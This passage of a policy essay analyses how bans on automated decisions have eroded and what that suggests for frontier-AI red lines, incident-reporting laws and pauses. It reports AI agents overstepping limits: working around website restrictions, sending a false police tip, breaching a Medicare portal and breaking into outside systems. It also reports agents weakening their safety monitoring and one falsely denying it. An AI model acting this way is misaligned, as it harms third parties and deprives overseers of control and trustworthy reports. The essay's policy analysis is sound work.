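Cooley and the National Law Review both describe the original RAISE Act as including a yearly independent audit. But the version the legislature passed, S. 6953-B, required only a yearly review by the developer itself, so the amendment did not remove an audit requirement.

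Besides the bar, the amendment removed a provision that let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation. The new section on violations provides only for penalties. The maximum penalty for a first violation would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold. But the amendment also created an office to administer the law. Every three months, large developers must send this office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models that they use internally.

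Section 1428 of the amended act is nearly a bright-line prohibition. It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, listing the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. An official can check compliance by looking in a register, which would have been impossible with a bar on unreasonable risk. However, a properly registered company complies with this rule even if its model is dangerous.

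Both states also require developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company's own promises can become legally binding. New York's law requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. Such rules give outsiders more than the voluntary system did, but they also give companies a legal reason to promise less. There is no evidence that this affected Anthropic's rewrite. The company handles these legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

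### When the companies reported their incidents in 2026

These laws rely on prompt reports. In 2026, experience with AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software and websites) gave an early indication of how quickly voluntary reports are made.

"Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use", which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam. The police called the two months it took to detect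 and report the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times.

Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The most serious case affecting a government outside the US was a breach of an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age reported that Australia's prime minister said the breach had minor direct effects but was "completely unacceptable".

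| Incident | Date of the event | Date of the report | Shortest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare data portal | June 2026 | September 2026, to the Australian government | 63 days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July 2026 | 9 October 2026, to the public | 70 days |

The last column assumes that each event happened on the last day of its month and that the Australian government heard on 1 September. Even so, the Medicare gap is 21 times New York's 72-hour limit and four times California's 15 days.

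The new laws would probably not have shortened either delay, because they define a critical safety incident narrowly. California and New York now use nearly the same four categories:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
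- deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A breach of a data portal that injures nobody fits none of these well, and a false tip fits them even less. New York's original definition was wider and included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that a minor breach gave no such evidence, but it would have had to consider this within three days of learning the facts.

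On 20 October OpenAI said that two agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one had falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News. This looks like the deception that the statutes describe. But the developer is the first to judge whether such behaviour materially raised the risk of a catastrophe, using records that nobody else has, and it could say that it did not.

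The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers an incident or learns enough to suspect one. Philadelphia complained in part that Anthropic took so long to notice, and a 72-hour limit would not fix that. A duty to monitor agents would address the delay more directly than a shorter deadline. The reports do not go to the people affected. In New York they go to the new office, which may share them with other government bodies, and they are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. Under these rules alone, a police department or a foreign government could remain unaware of an incident that affected it.

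### Whether a pause hands over the lead

The best argument for moving from promises to reports is that a pause by one company may achieve nothing. If a less careful developer is close behind, it will release an equally dangerous model a few months later. Outsiders also learn very little from an unkept promise, whereas published reports let them see what went wrong. Much of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 comes from the developers. In September, for example, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and judged the models' behaviour misaligned.

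Information is most useful when someone can act on it. California could suspend the permits for Cruise's driverless cars, but SB 53 gives the state no similar power over AI models.

The argument about the lead also depends on how long the pause is compared with the lead. A company that is three months ahead and pauses for six weeks still has half its lead. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay while it is clearly ahead follows this reasoning. But developers rarely know how close their competitors are, and a company that wants to continue can always assume they are close.

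In June 2026 Anthropic wanted developers to have a way to slow down or pause, but warned that unilateral slowdowns could backfire (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). On 30 November it slowed down on its own, postponing training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well the model follows human intentions and values. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) described the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

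Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. But he argues that developers must slow down, and he wants legislation that includes a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. Nolan reports that this would mean waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but thinks the standards Anthropic offers as an example to the industry are still "woefully inadequate".

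The November pause weakens the claim that a company cannot afford to slow down alone. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But the pause came under pressure, days after a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters. Six weeks also gave customers little time to leave.

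The pause does not restore the 2023 promise either. Anthropic had clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, so the November decision was voluntary. Under the old policy, a failed test would have started a pause, which would have ended only when safeguards were finished or the test was shown to have been too cautious. The chief executive chose to start this pause, and Anthropic can extend it in January if it is not satisfied with its own progress.

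## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares thirteen rules from the fields described so far. Its last column lists the results of the three tests for erosion in order: whether a written ban existed, whether it now covers less, and whether a disclosure or attribution rule replaced it.

| Field | Original rule | Present rule | Years between | What replaced it | Three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
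| French public administration | No decision based on an automated profile alone (1978) | Algorithms may decide, with notice and appeal (2018) | 40 | Conditional permission, mostly disclosure | Yes, yes, yes |
| British data protection | Solely automated decisions only on three grounds (2018) | Almost any legal ground, stricter for sensitive data (2026) | 8 | Conditional permission | Yes, yes, partly |
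| German credit scores | No solely automated decisions (2001) | The ban covers scores that lenders draw on strongly (2023) | 13, until a court read it narrowly | Nothing, and the EU court restored it | Yes, until 2023, no |
| American credit scoring | No ban | Reasons for refusals, some forbidden inputs | None | Nothing to replace | No |
| Autopilots | Off below 500 feet or higher (by 1965) | Height depends on the certified manual (2014) | 49 | Conditional permission | Yes, yes, no |
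| Automatic steering | Off above 12 km/h (2008 text) | Approved systems up to 130 km/h (2023) | 15 | Conditional permission, with national attribution rules | Yes, yes, partly |
| A driver in every car | Required by treaty (1968) | Approved systems satisfy the rule (2022) | 54 | Deeming provision | Disputed, yes, partly |
| Autonomous weapons | No ban | Guiding principles (2019) | None | Nothing to replace | No |
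| Prescription renewals in Utah | Licensed professionals only | Software from approved companies (2025) | Temporary waiver | Conditional permission and disclosure | Yes, yes, partly |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Pause if safeguards lag (2023) | Delay only in some competitive positions (2026) | About 2½ | Disclosure | Yes, yes, yes |
| New York's bar on dangerous models | No release at unreasonable risk (2025) | Publish plans, report incidents (2026) | Under 1 | Disclosure | Yes, yes, yes |
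| French court judgments | No basis in a personality profile (1978) | Much the same | Still in force | Nothing | Yes, no, no |
| Airline crews | At least two pilots | The same | Still in force | Nothing | Yes, no, no |

Nine of the eleven bans weakened, including the German ban, which later recovered, and the driver requirement, which may never have been a ban on machines. Only three of the bans pass every test, and those three were replaced mainly by disclosure rules. The most common replacement was a conditional permission, and no ban in the table turned into an attribution rule alone. The purest attribution rules, such as Australia's section 495A and the responsibility of the pilot in command, arose where there had been no express ban.

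### Six routes

Each route by which a ban weakened has one case that shows it best:

- An exception grew. The European rule on automated decisions began as a draft with no exceptions, then gained them for contracts, statutes and consent, and Britain finally made permission the default.
- A narrow word left most of the conduct outside. The French law of 1978 stopped companies only from relying *solely* on a profile.
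- The decision moved to another firm. German lenders left the scoring to SCHUFA.
- A certificate of safety took the place of the limit, as with autopilots.
- A human joined the process for form, as the appeal court in Amsterdam found at Uber.
- Competitors set the pace, which was Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing its promise.

An organisation can hire a token reviewer or move a calculation elsewhere without a legislature's permission. Courts can close these routes, as they did in the SCHUFA and Uber cases. Exceptions and certificates require a public act by a legislature or regulator, so they are easier to notice and harder to undo. Only certificates depend on evidence about the machine.

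### Why clear rules blur

Clear rules in other areas of law also become vague. "Crystals and Mud in Property Law", a 1988 essay reprinted in Rose (1994), *Property and Persuasion*, argues that property law keeps alternating between clear rules (crystals) and vague ones (mud). Under early English mortgages, a borrower who missed the repayment day lost the land, whatever the excuse. Courts of equity later gave borrowers more time. Lenders drafted contracts to avoid this, and in 1878 the US Supreme Court held that borrowers could not bargain the protection away. Lenders also used instalment sales, which California's courts enforced strictly in the 1890s but were treating more like mortgages by the 1960s.

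Rose attributes the cycle to when people look at a rule. Legislators and contracting parties write rules in advance and want certainty. Judges see disputes afterwards, when someone may lose a home over a small lapse, and they make exceptions. Their cases involve "ninnies, hard-luck cases, and the occasional scoundrels". Eventually the exceptions become so confusing that someone writes a new clear rule.

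The autopilot limit gathered exceptions until the FAA rewrote it, which fits the blurring half of the cycle. The sharpening half is rarer, and one example, the end of the exemption for single-pilot Citation jets, may not last.

The roles are also reversed. Legislatures, regulators and a company's board did most of the loosening in the table, while the EU's highest court tightened a ban. Rose's explanation can account for this, because judges tend to help whoever faces a disproportionate loss. In the mortgage cases the strict rule caused that loss, whereas the ban protects a borrower who is refused a loan.

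A clearer rule can be less strict. New York removed a vague bar on unreasonable risk and added a precise duty to file a disclosure statement, and the change gave developers more freedom. Rose points out that vague rules can work well among people who deal with one another repeatedly and share an understanding of the terms. Aircraft manufacturers and certification engineers probably have such an understanding, but a bank and an applicant it will never see again do not, which is one reason "meaningful" involvement is so hard to enforce in lending.

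### Four kinds of change

*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2012) offers a more general account. It distinguishes four ways institutions change and predicts which will occur based on how easily defenders of a rule can block change and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing it.

| Kind of change | What happens | When to expect it | Closest case |
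|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old one | Weak power to block, little discretion | New York's bar |
| Layering | Lawmakers add rules to the old one | Strong power to block, little discretion | The driver requirement |
| Drift | The rule stays, but changed circumstances alter its effect | Strong power to block, much discretion | Doctors' signatures at Cigna |
| Conversion | The rule stays, but people interpret and use it differently | Weak power to block, much discretion | German credit scores |

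The driver requirement fits the pattern best. A third of the treaty's parties could have stopped the amendment, and "shall have a driver" left little room for interpretation, so governments kept the sentence and added Article 34bis. Cigna is a looser match because no ban on machines was in force there, though its doctors also kept signing refusals while software changed what a signature involved.

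Anthropic's promise does not fit the theory well. Because its board could amend the policy and the thresholds had become hard to judge, the theory would predict conversion, but the company openly replaced the promise. New York also fits poorly. The theory treats veto power mainly as a defence of existing rules, whereas the governor threatened a veto to remove a rule that legislators had just passed. The theory's account of erosion does not apply to credit scoring in the United States or to autonomous weapons, because neither field had a ban to erode.

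Reinterpretation can also strengthen a rule. Mahoney and Thelen cite the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress made weak in 1964. Officials, civil rights groups and courts then built one of the world's strongest affirmative action regimes on it. The EU court's reading of "decision" in the SCHUFA case also strengthened a rule, though to a lesser extent.

Scholars of international norms disagree about how often norms die. *Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) concludes from six case studies that when challengers are stronger than defenders, a precise norm dies if its surroundings change, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in stable surroundings survives with a narrower scope. The steering limit and the German reading of "decision" are consistent with this. *Why norms rarely die* argues instead that people usually change a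 norm's scope or add exceptions, and counts even the norm against torture as alive. The autopilot limit supports that view, because the original reason for it still applied after the fixed heights were gone.

Some of the disagreement comes from how scholars measure norms. According to *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), different scholars look at a norm's legal character, compliance with it or agreement with it, and they often reach competing conclusions. For example, Article 22 was intact as law between 2018 and 2022, but Uber was not complying with it.

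### Three readings of the record

The most reassuring explanation is that societies learned that the machines were safe. If so, rules should loosen after evidence of safety and tighten after evidence of danger. Aviation largely fits this pattern. Regulators approved automatic landing after engineers had proved it reliable, and refused single-pilot airliners because nobody could prove that they were reliable. Car regulators also asked for evidence at each step.

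In the other cases, learning about safety explains little of the change. Utah approved its pilot before it had data on renewals, Britain relaxed Article 22 after complaints about cost, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when danger was becoming harder to rule out. Djeffal suggests that European lawmakers changed their rule partly because they came to see the technology's potential as well as its risks, but a useful program may still be wrong about an individual such as the baker.

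Perhaps instead the bans were too broad from the start. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) similarly judge that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that control is possible in specific cases. If so, exceptions should permit harmless conduct and keep the core of the ban. French administrative law comes close to this, since it allowed algorithms to make routine decisions but still bars public bodies from relying solely on algorithms that rewrite their own rules without control. The steering limit had also excluded systems that could do more than park a car.

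In other cases, the rule first stopped covering the situations at its core. In Germany, credit scoring escaped the ban, although the 1995 directive had given it as an example. Anthropic's promise now lapses in the situation where it would matter most. Excessive breadth in the original rules cannot explain either change.

The third possibility is that the record overstates how often bans fail, because a ban that nobody challenges produces few lawsuits and little news. Suppose legislatures had passed 100 bans on decisions by machines and 15 had weakened. A researcher who found nine of those 15, but only two of the 85 that held, would conclude that 82% of bans weaken. The table also contains nine bans that weakened and two that held, so it would look the same whether 15% of bans weaken or most do.

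Because the sample is selective, the proportion in the table cannot be used to estimate how often bans weaken, though selection does not explain why any particular ban weakened. A reliable estimate would need a less selective sample. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate are under no oversight, but this figure covers only whether anyone checks compliance and does not show how many of the bans lasted.

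### Features of the bans that held

Several features are common among the durable bans, but each has a counterexample:

- A breach leaves evidence. French courts and airlines could hardly break their bans routinely without anyone noticing. But the steering limit was even easier to check, and it still went.
- Influential people would lose something if the ban ended. Judges, pilots and the leaders of nuclear powers all have reasons to defend human control, but Utah's medical board opposed the prescription pilot and lost.
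- Those who want change must prove that it is safe. This has kept two pilots in the cockpit. Manufacturers met the same burden for autopilots, and the ban shrank.
- Those whom the ban binds cannot relax it themselves. French judges would need Parliament, whereas Anthropic needed only its own board. Yet the parties to the Vienna Convention needed wide agreement and obtained it.
- The reason for the ban does not depend on the machine's mistakes. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warn that if campaigners object only that weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians, the weapons become acceptable once they can. The French wish to keep judgments humane has no such expiry date, but the same wish lay behind the rule for administrations, which Parliament loosened.
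- Breaking the ban would gain little. CNAS's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contrasts nuclear with chemical weapons to show when states want arms control. Most states have renounced chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals. Governments also banned blinding lasers, for which they had little military use. Automating French judgments, however, could save a good deal of money.

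Saying that a ban "held" may also mean only that its text survives. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is still in force, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the convention as an example of how hard verification is. Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches are also hard to verify.

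With so few cases, a feature can easily appear to matter by chance. Suppose each of the eleven bans had a 50% chance of having some irrelevant feature. There is about a 6% chance that both durable bans would have it and at least six of the nine others would lack it. Among 20 irrelevant features, we should therefore expect about one to look this convincing. The cases are also not independent, because the French, German and British data protection rules share an ancestor.

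The French law of 1978 offers the cleanest comparison, since one article covered both courts and administrations and only the ban for courts lasted. But the two bans differed in their wording and in the standing of the people they protected, so the comparison cannot show which difference preserved the ban for courts.

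## What the pattern predicts for red lines on frontier AI

Each feature that durable bans share has a counterexample, so these features are a weak basis for forecasting. They still allow testable predictions, and the red lines proposed since 2024 are specific enough for such predictions.

### What the proposals would forbid

In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have all won computing's Turing Award, attended, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The group set out five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

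- have the ability to copy or improve itself unless a human explicitly approves and assists
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross another line.

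Three of these lines restrict what a system is able to do, even if it never uses the ability. A regulator can test for an ability before release, but learns of a forbidden act only after it happens. But such a line may also cover harmless software, since a model good enough to install programs on a rented server may well be able to install itself.

Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, urging governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society run the campaign. They give examples of red lines but leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

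One of their examples would ban systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This is looser than the Beijing wording because it adds "significantly" and drops the requirement for human assistance. A manager could therefore authorise a process in which nobody took part. The word "solely" left most profiling by French companies outside the 1978 law, and "significantly" could similarly leave much self-improvement outside this ban.

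### What governments have signed

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026). A 21st country had joined by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and called for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", which is a much weaker power than stopping a developer.

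The Paris Call followed on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, as signatories. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The developers promised to have ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The governments recognised that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, which is a request for an attribution rule. CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth.

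On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). It could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

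None of these texts prohibits any action by an AI system, so governments will almost certainly miss the Global Call's deadline. The nearest thing to a shared prohibition concerns nuclear weapons. In September 2024, about 60 states made a non-binding promise in Seoul to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not join, according to GZERO Media (2024). China accepted narrower wording in Lima two months later.

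### Four candidate lines

Two features of durable bans, who must prove that a change is safe and who can relax the rule, depend on how governments draft a red line. The other four depend on its subject. The table scores them, with one point for "yes" and half a point for "partly".

| Feature | Self-replication | Self-improvement | Autonomous cyberattack | Nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A breach leaves evidence | Partly: copies run on other people's machines | No: the work happens inside the developer | Partly: victims see the damage but may not know who caused it | No: the software is secret |
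| Influential people would lose if the line went | Yes: developers would lose control of their models | Partly: some of the developers' own staff | Yes: banks, hospitals and utilities | Yes: heads of state |
| The reason survives better machines | Yes: a flawless copy is still out of control | Partly: some would accept it once alignment is solved | Yes: a skilled intruder is still an intruder | Yes: it concerns who should decide |
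| Breaking the line gains little | Partly: firms gain little, but an attacker might gain more | No | No | Partly: countries that fear a first strike may gain |
| Total out of 4 | 3 | 1 | 2½ | 2½ |

These scores are judgments, and another reader could reasonably score a cell half a point higher or lower. Self-improvement would still come last if its total rose by half a point and the other three totals each fell by half a point. The order of the other three is less certain.

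Self-replication means that a model copies itself to a computer it isn't authorised to use, and runs there. A workable red line would have to allow ordinary copying, such as a developer running thousands of instances of a model for customers. The ban may also come late. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite forecasts in which the median expert expected models to be able to replicate and spread on the internet in 2027. Once released models have the ability, banning it would mean withdrawing them, so governments will probably ban the act instead. If they do, the pattern predicts that the rule will still forbid the same conduct five years later. An exception for commercial products within that time would prove this prediction wrong.

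Whether an AI cyberattack crosses a red line depends on the line's threshold. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* lists "no breaking into computer systems" as a possible line, which would be close to a bright-line prohibition. Several developers' models crossed it during tests in 2026. The Beijing line applies only when there are serious losses, which those break-ins do not appear to have caused. Governments also use hackers, and companies pay people to attack their systems to find weaknesses. The pattern therefore predicts that any agreed line will have a harm threshold and will exempt authorised testing and governments' own operations. This prediction would be wrong if the United States, China or Russia accepted a line that bound its own intelligence services.

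The Global Call's example on nuclear command is wider than the Lima statement, since it covers "critical command-and-control decisions" as well as launch authority. Guterres told the Security Council that the decision must rest "with human beings alone", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The pattern predicts that, until at least 2035, no nuclear power will publicly give a machine the authority to launch, and none will let outsiders inspect its command software to check whether a machine has that authority.

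### What approval would mean for self-improvement

A ban on self-improvement "without human approval" is already a rule about human responsibility. It allows any self-improvement that someone approves, so its strength depends on what approval involves.

Developers already use models to write code, run experiments and test other models. According to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, experts who discussed a red line at a London meeting in December 2025 said that AI-driven self-improvement had begun, which would make any threshold look arbitrary. Some proposed a narrower ban on models that update their own weights while running. An auditor could check this by comparing the weights before and after use, but the ban would not cover a model that writes the training code for its successor.

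In October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. Companies rarely release such figures. At that level, approval takes little extra effort, because the person who approves a change has usually worked on it. As that percentage falls, more of the approvers will have had no part in the work.

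Suppose a developer requires a person to spend ten minutes reviewing every change that no human worked on, and its reviewers work 40 hours a week.

| Changes needing a human | Code changes a week | Changes left for review | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 10,000 | 1,200 | 5 |
| 50% | 30,000 | 15,000 | 63 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 375 |

A large company could afford 375 reviewers, but they may not catch much, since people in experiments often missed defects in code that had passed automatic checks. They would also slow the company down while its competitors skipped human review.

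The easier course is to approve more at once. One executive could authorise a whole training run, or authorise a system to keep improving the company's models until the end of the year. Either would count as explicit authorisation under the Global Call's wording. The Beijing wording is harder to satisfy because a human must also assist, but an engineer who types "make the training code faster" could claim to have assisted.

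A minimum human share would not solve this. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes and people contribute to 100 of them, or 10%. If it bundles each of those 100 with nine machine-made changes, it has 100 larger changes, and the share with a human contribution rises to 100% without people doing any more work.

Participants in the London meeting expected such evasion. The Future Society reports that they thought governments and developers would probably call superficial oversight sufficient, arguing that their country must win the AI race.

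A waiting period, such as the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants before a much more powerful model may help build its successor, avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build a model and starts each one as soon as the previous one is allowed to help. Without a wait, it builds about two models a year. If AI cuts the work to 30 days, it builds 12 a year without a wait, about eight with Anthropic's own 14-day version, and three with a 90-day wait. So a wait restricts developers more as people do less of the work, while an approval rule restricts them less.

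This overstates the effect, since a developer could carry on with its older models during the wait. The phrase "much more powerful" is also a weak point. If the rule applied to models at least 30% better on some test, a developer could avoid it with two releases that each improved by 15%, for a total gain of 32%.

Lifland's more basic objection, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), is that a domestic limit would not be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, development would resume, as slowly as the lead allowed.

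OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a different kind of limit. It argues for "evolving" limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the safeguards requirement, which would put the burden of proof on developers, as certification does in aviation. It is a reasonable complaint about the evolving limits until somebody says who may change them and on what evidence.

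The record suggests that if a legislature requires human approval for self-improvement, developers will comply within three years by approving whole training runs, and the regulator will accept this. The prediction would be wrong if a regulator or court penalised a developer because its approvals were a formality, which is in effect what the Amsterdam appeal court found about human review at Uber. A waiting period should be easier to enforce, but it will come under pressure whenever a foreign competitor catches up.

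### Where attribution stops working

All these predictions treat past bans as a guide, but the errors at stake in those bans were mostly frequent and limited in harm. When a bank's program wrongly refuses the baker a loan for an oven, the loss is roughly the value of the loan, and money can put most of the harm right. Similar errors happen thousands of times, so a regulator can measure how often they occur. A legislature that replaced a ban with an attribution rule could therefore expect the bank to pay for its mistakes and learn from them.

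Where errors could kill, regulators assigned responsibility but also required proof in advance. An automatic landing system needed that proof before it carried passengers, even though an accident would be limited to one aircraft and the people near it. According to Xinhua, Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy earned trust because "we acted to hold their makers to account". Makers in all three fields also need permission before they sell or operate anything, so the examples support certification at least as much as accountability.

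Attribution works badly when a harm is irreversible, because a court can only order payment afterwards. It also works badly when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for, because the company then has too little reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell described this as the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper.

Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $5 trillion. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $200 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $2.5 billion a year and the company's expected loss by $100 million. If the safeguard cost $1 billion a year, the company would have no financial reason to buy it, even if courts worked perfectly and every victim sued.

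The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps what the industry must pay for an accident, currently at roughly $16 billion, because companies would not build reactors under unlimited liability. The cap was tolerable partly because the law did not depend on liability to prevent accidents. The government also licenses every reactor and can shut it down.

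Some victims may have nobody they can successfully sue. The developer may be bankrupt, or a stranger may have downloaded its model, removed the safeguards and disappeared. The victim may live in a country whose courts cannot reach the company. In the United States, legal protections written for military equipment can shield AI companies from liability when their models fail, even if the companies should have foreseen the risk, according to the policy paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026).

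These limits do not affect the four red lines equally. Attribution suits an AI cyberattack that closes a hospital's booking system for a day, because the harm is bounded. An attack that cuts off a country's electricity for a month may cause more harm than anyone could compensate. A wrongful nuclear launch is the extreme case, since nobody could pay for the damage and there might be no court left to hear the case. Attribution fits self-improvement poorly because self-improvement may do no harm by itself and only make later harm possible, so nobody would have grounds to sue when stopping it would help.

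### The case for learning first

Opponents of early bans argue that legislators usually misjudge machines they have not yet seen. The record gives them some support. French legislators in 1977 worried about a distant scenario, and the rule they wrote for companies barely touched ordinary scoring. Anthropic downgraded its own self-replication threshold after a year. If a treaty had contained the original threshold, correcting it might have taken a decade.

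A ban can also stop regulators from finding out whether it was needed. Waymo's crash figures exist because American states let its cars drive, and developers could report their agents' break-ins only because the agents were running.

Another objection is the cost of compliance. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. AI safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that users can download and alter.

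Courts could also make developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes adding punitive damages to smaller cases in which a developer narrowly avoided something worse. If the developer in the example above had ten such cases a year, damages of $500 million in each would cover the full expected harm of $5 billion. But a court would have to estimate the one in 1,000 chance. The US Supreme Court also held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a court could award almost nothing for a near miss that hurt nobody.

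The argument for learning first is good where mistakes are frequent and survivable, as with small intrusions by AI agents. It is much weaker where the first serious mistake might be unrecoverable, because there would be no chance to learn from it. The argument also assumes that minor incidents resemble the catastrophe they are supposed to warn of, but if a model successfully deceived its developers, there would be no incident report.

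The two approaches can support each other. The Future Society argues that incident reports can supply the evidence for setting and adjusting red lines. This would need a wider definition of an incident than California and New York have adopted.

### What each side would build into a line

Both sides want measurable thresholds. The World Economic Forum's contributors say that a red line should be clear, concern something obviously unacceptable and apply everywhere. They acknowledge that a ban on advising about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because what counts as useful advice depends on what the user already knows. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that US agencies publish a common hazard scale within six months, like those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Sceptics argue that thresholds go out of date quickly. If developers can reach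 the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, a limit on computing power no longer covers the models it was meant to restrict.

To verify compliance, the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* want an international body like the one that inspects nuclear sites. They point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, did not stop the Soviet programme. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* says that developers must demonstrate to their own governments that their systems will not cross the lines. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei's proposals include evaluators who work inside the companies and a government power to block training or releases. Sacks's objection applies most strongly to these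 measures, because a small firm would pay much the same for an audit as a large one. Limiting them to the few companies that train the most capable models would address most of his objection, but would miss dangerous small models.

Supporters and opponents of red lines disagree most about how easy they should be to amend. Supporters want changes to be hard, so that no company or government can relax a rule when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic's board could. Opponents want regulators to be able to correct a rule when the evidence changes. The autopilot limit suggests a compromise, because the permitted height changed only when a manufacturer had proved how much height its aircraft might lose. A red line could work the same way: anyone could ask to change the threshold, but an outside body would first have to accept the evidence. This would require a measure of danger as definite as feet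 of altitude, and nobody has one for AI self-improvement.

Having few exceptions would help a red line last, and national security is the hardest exception to refuse. If the leading military powers stay outside an agreement, other governments still have some influence. In 2024, IDAIS proposed that countries make access to their markets conditional on an international audit of the regulations in the developer's home country. This could affect an American or Chinese company that wants customers abroad, but not a model that either government keeps for its own use.
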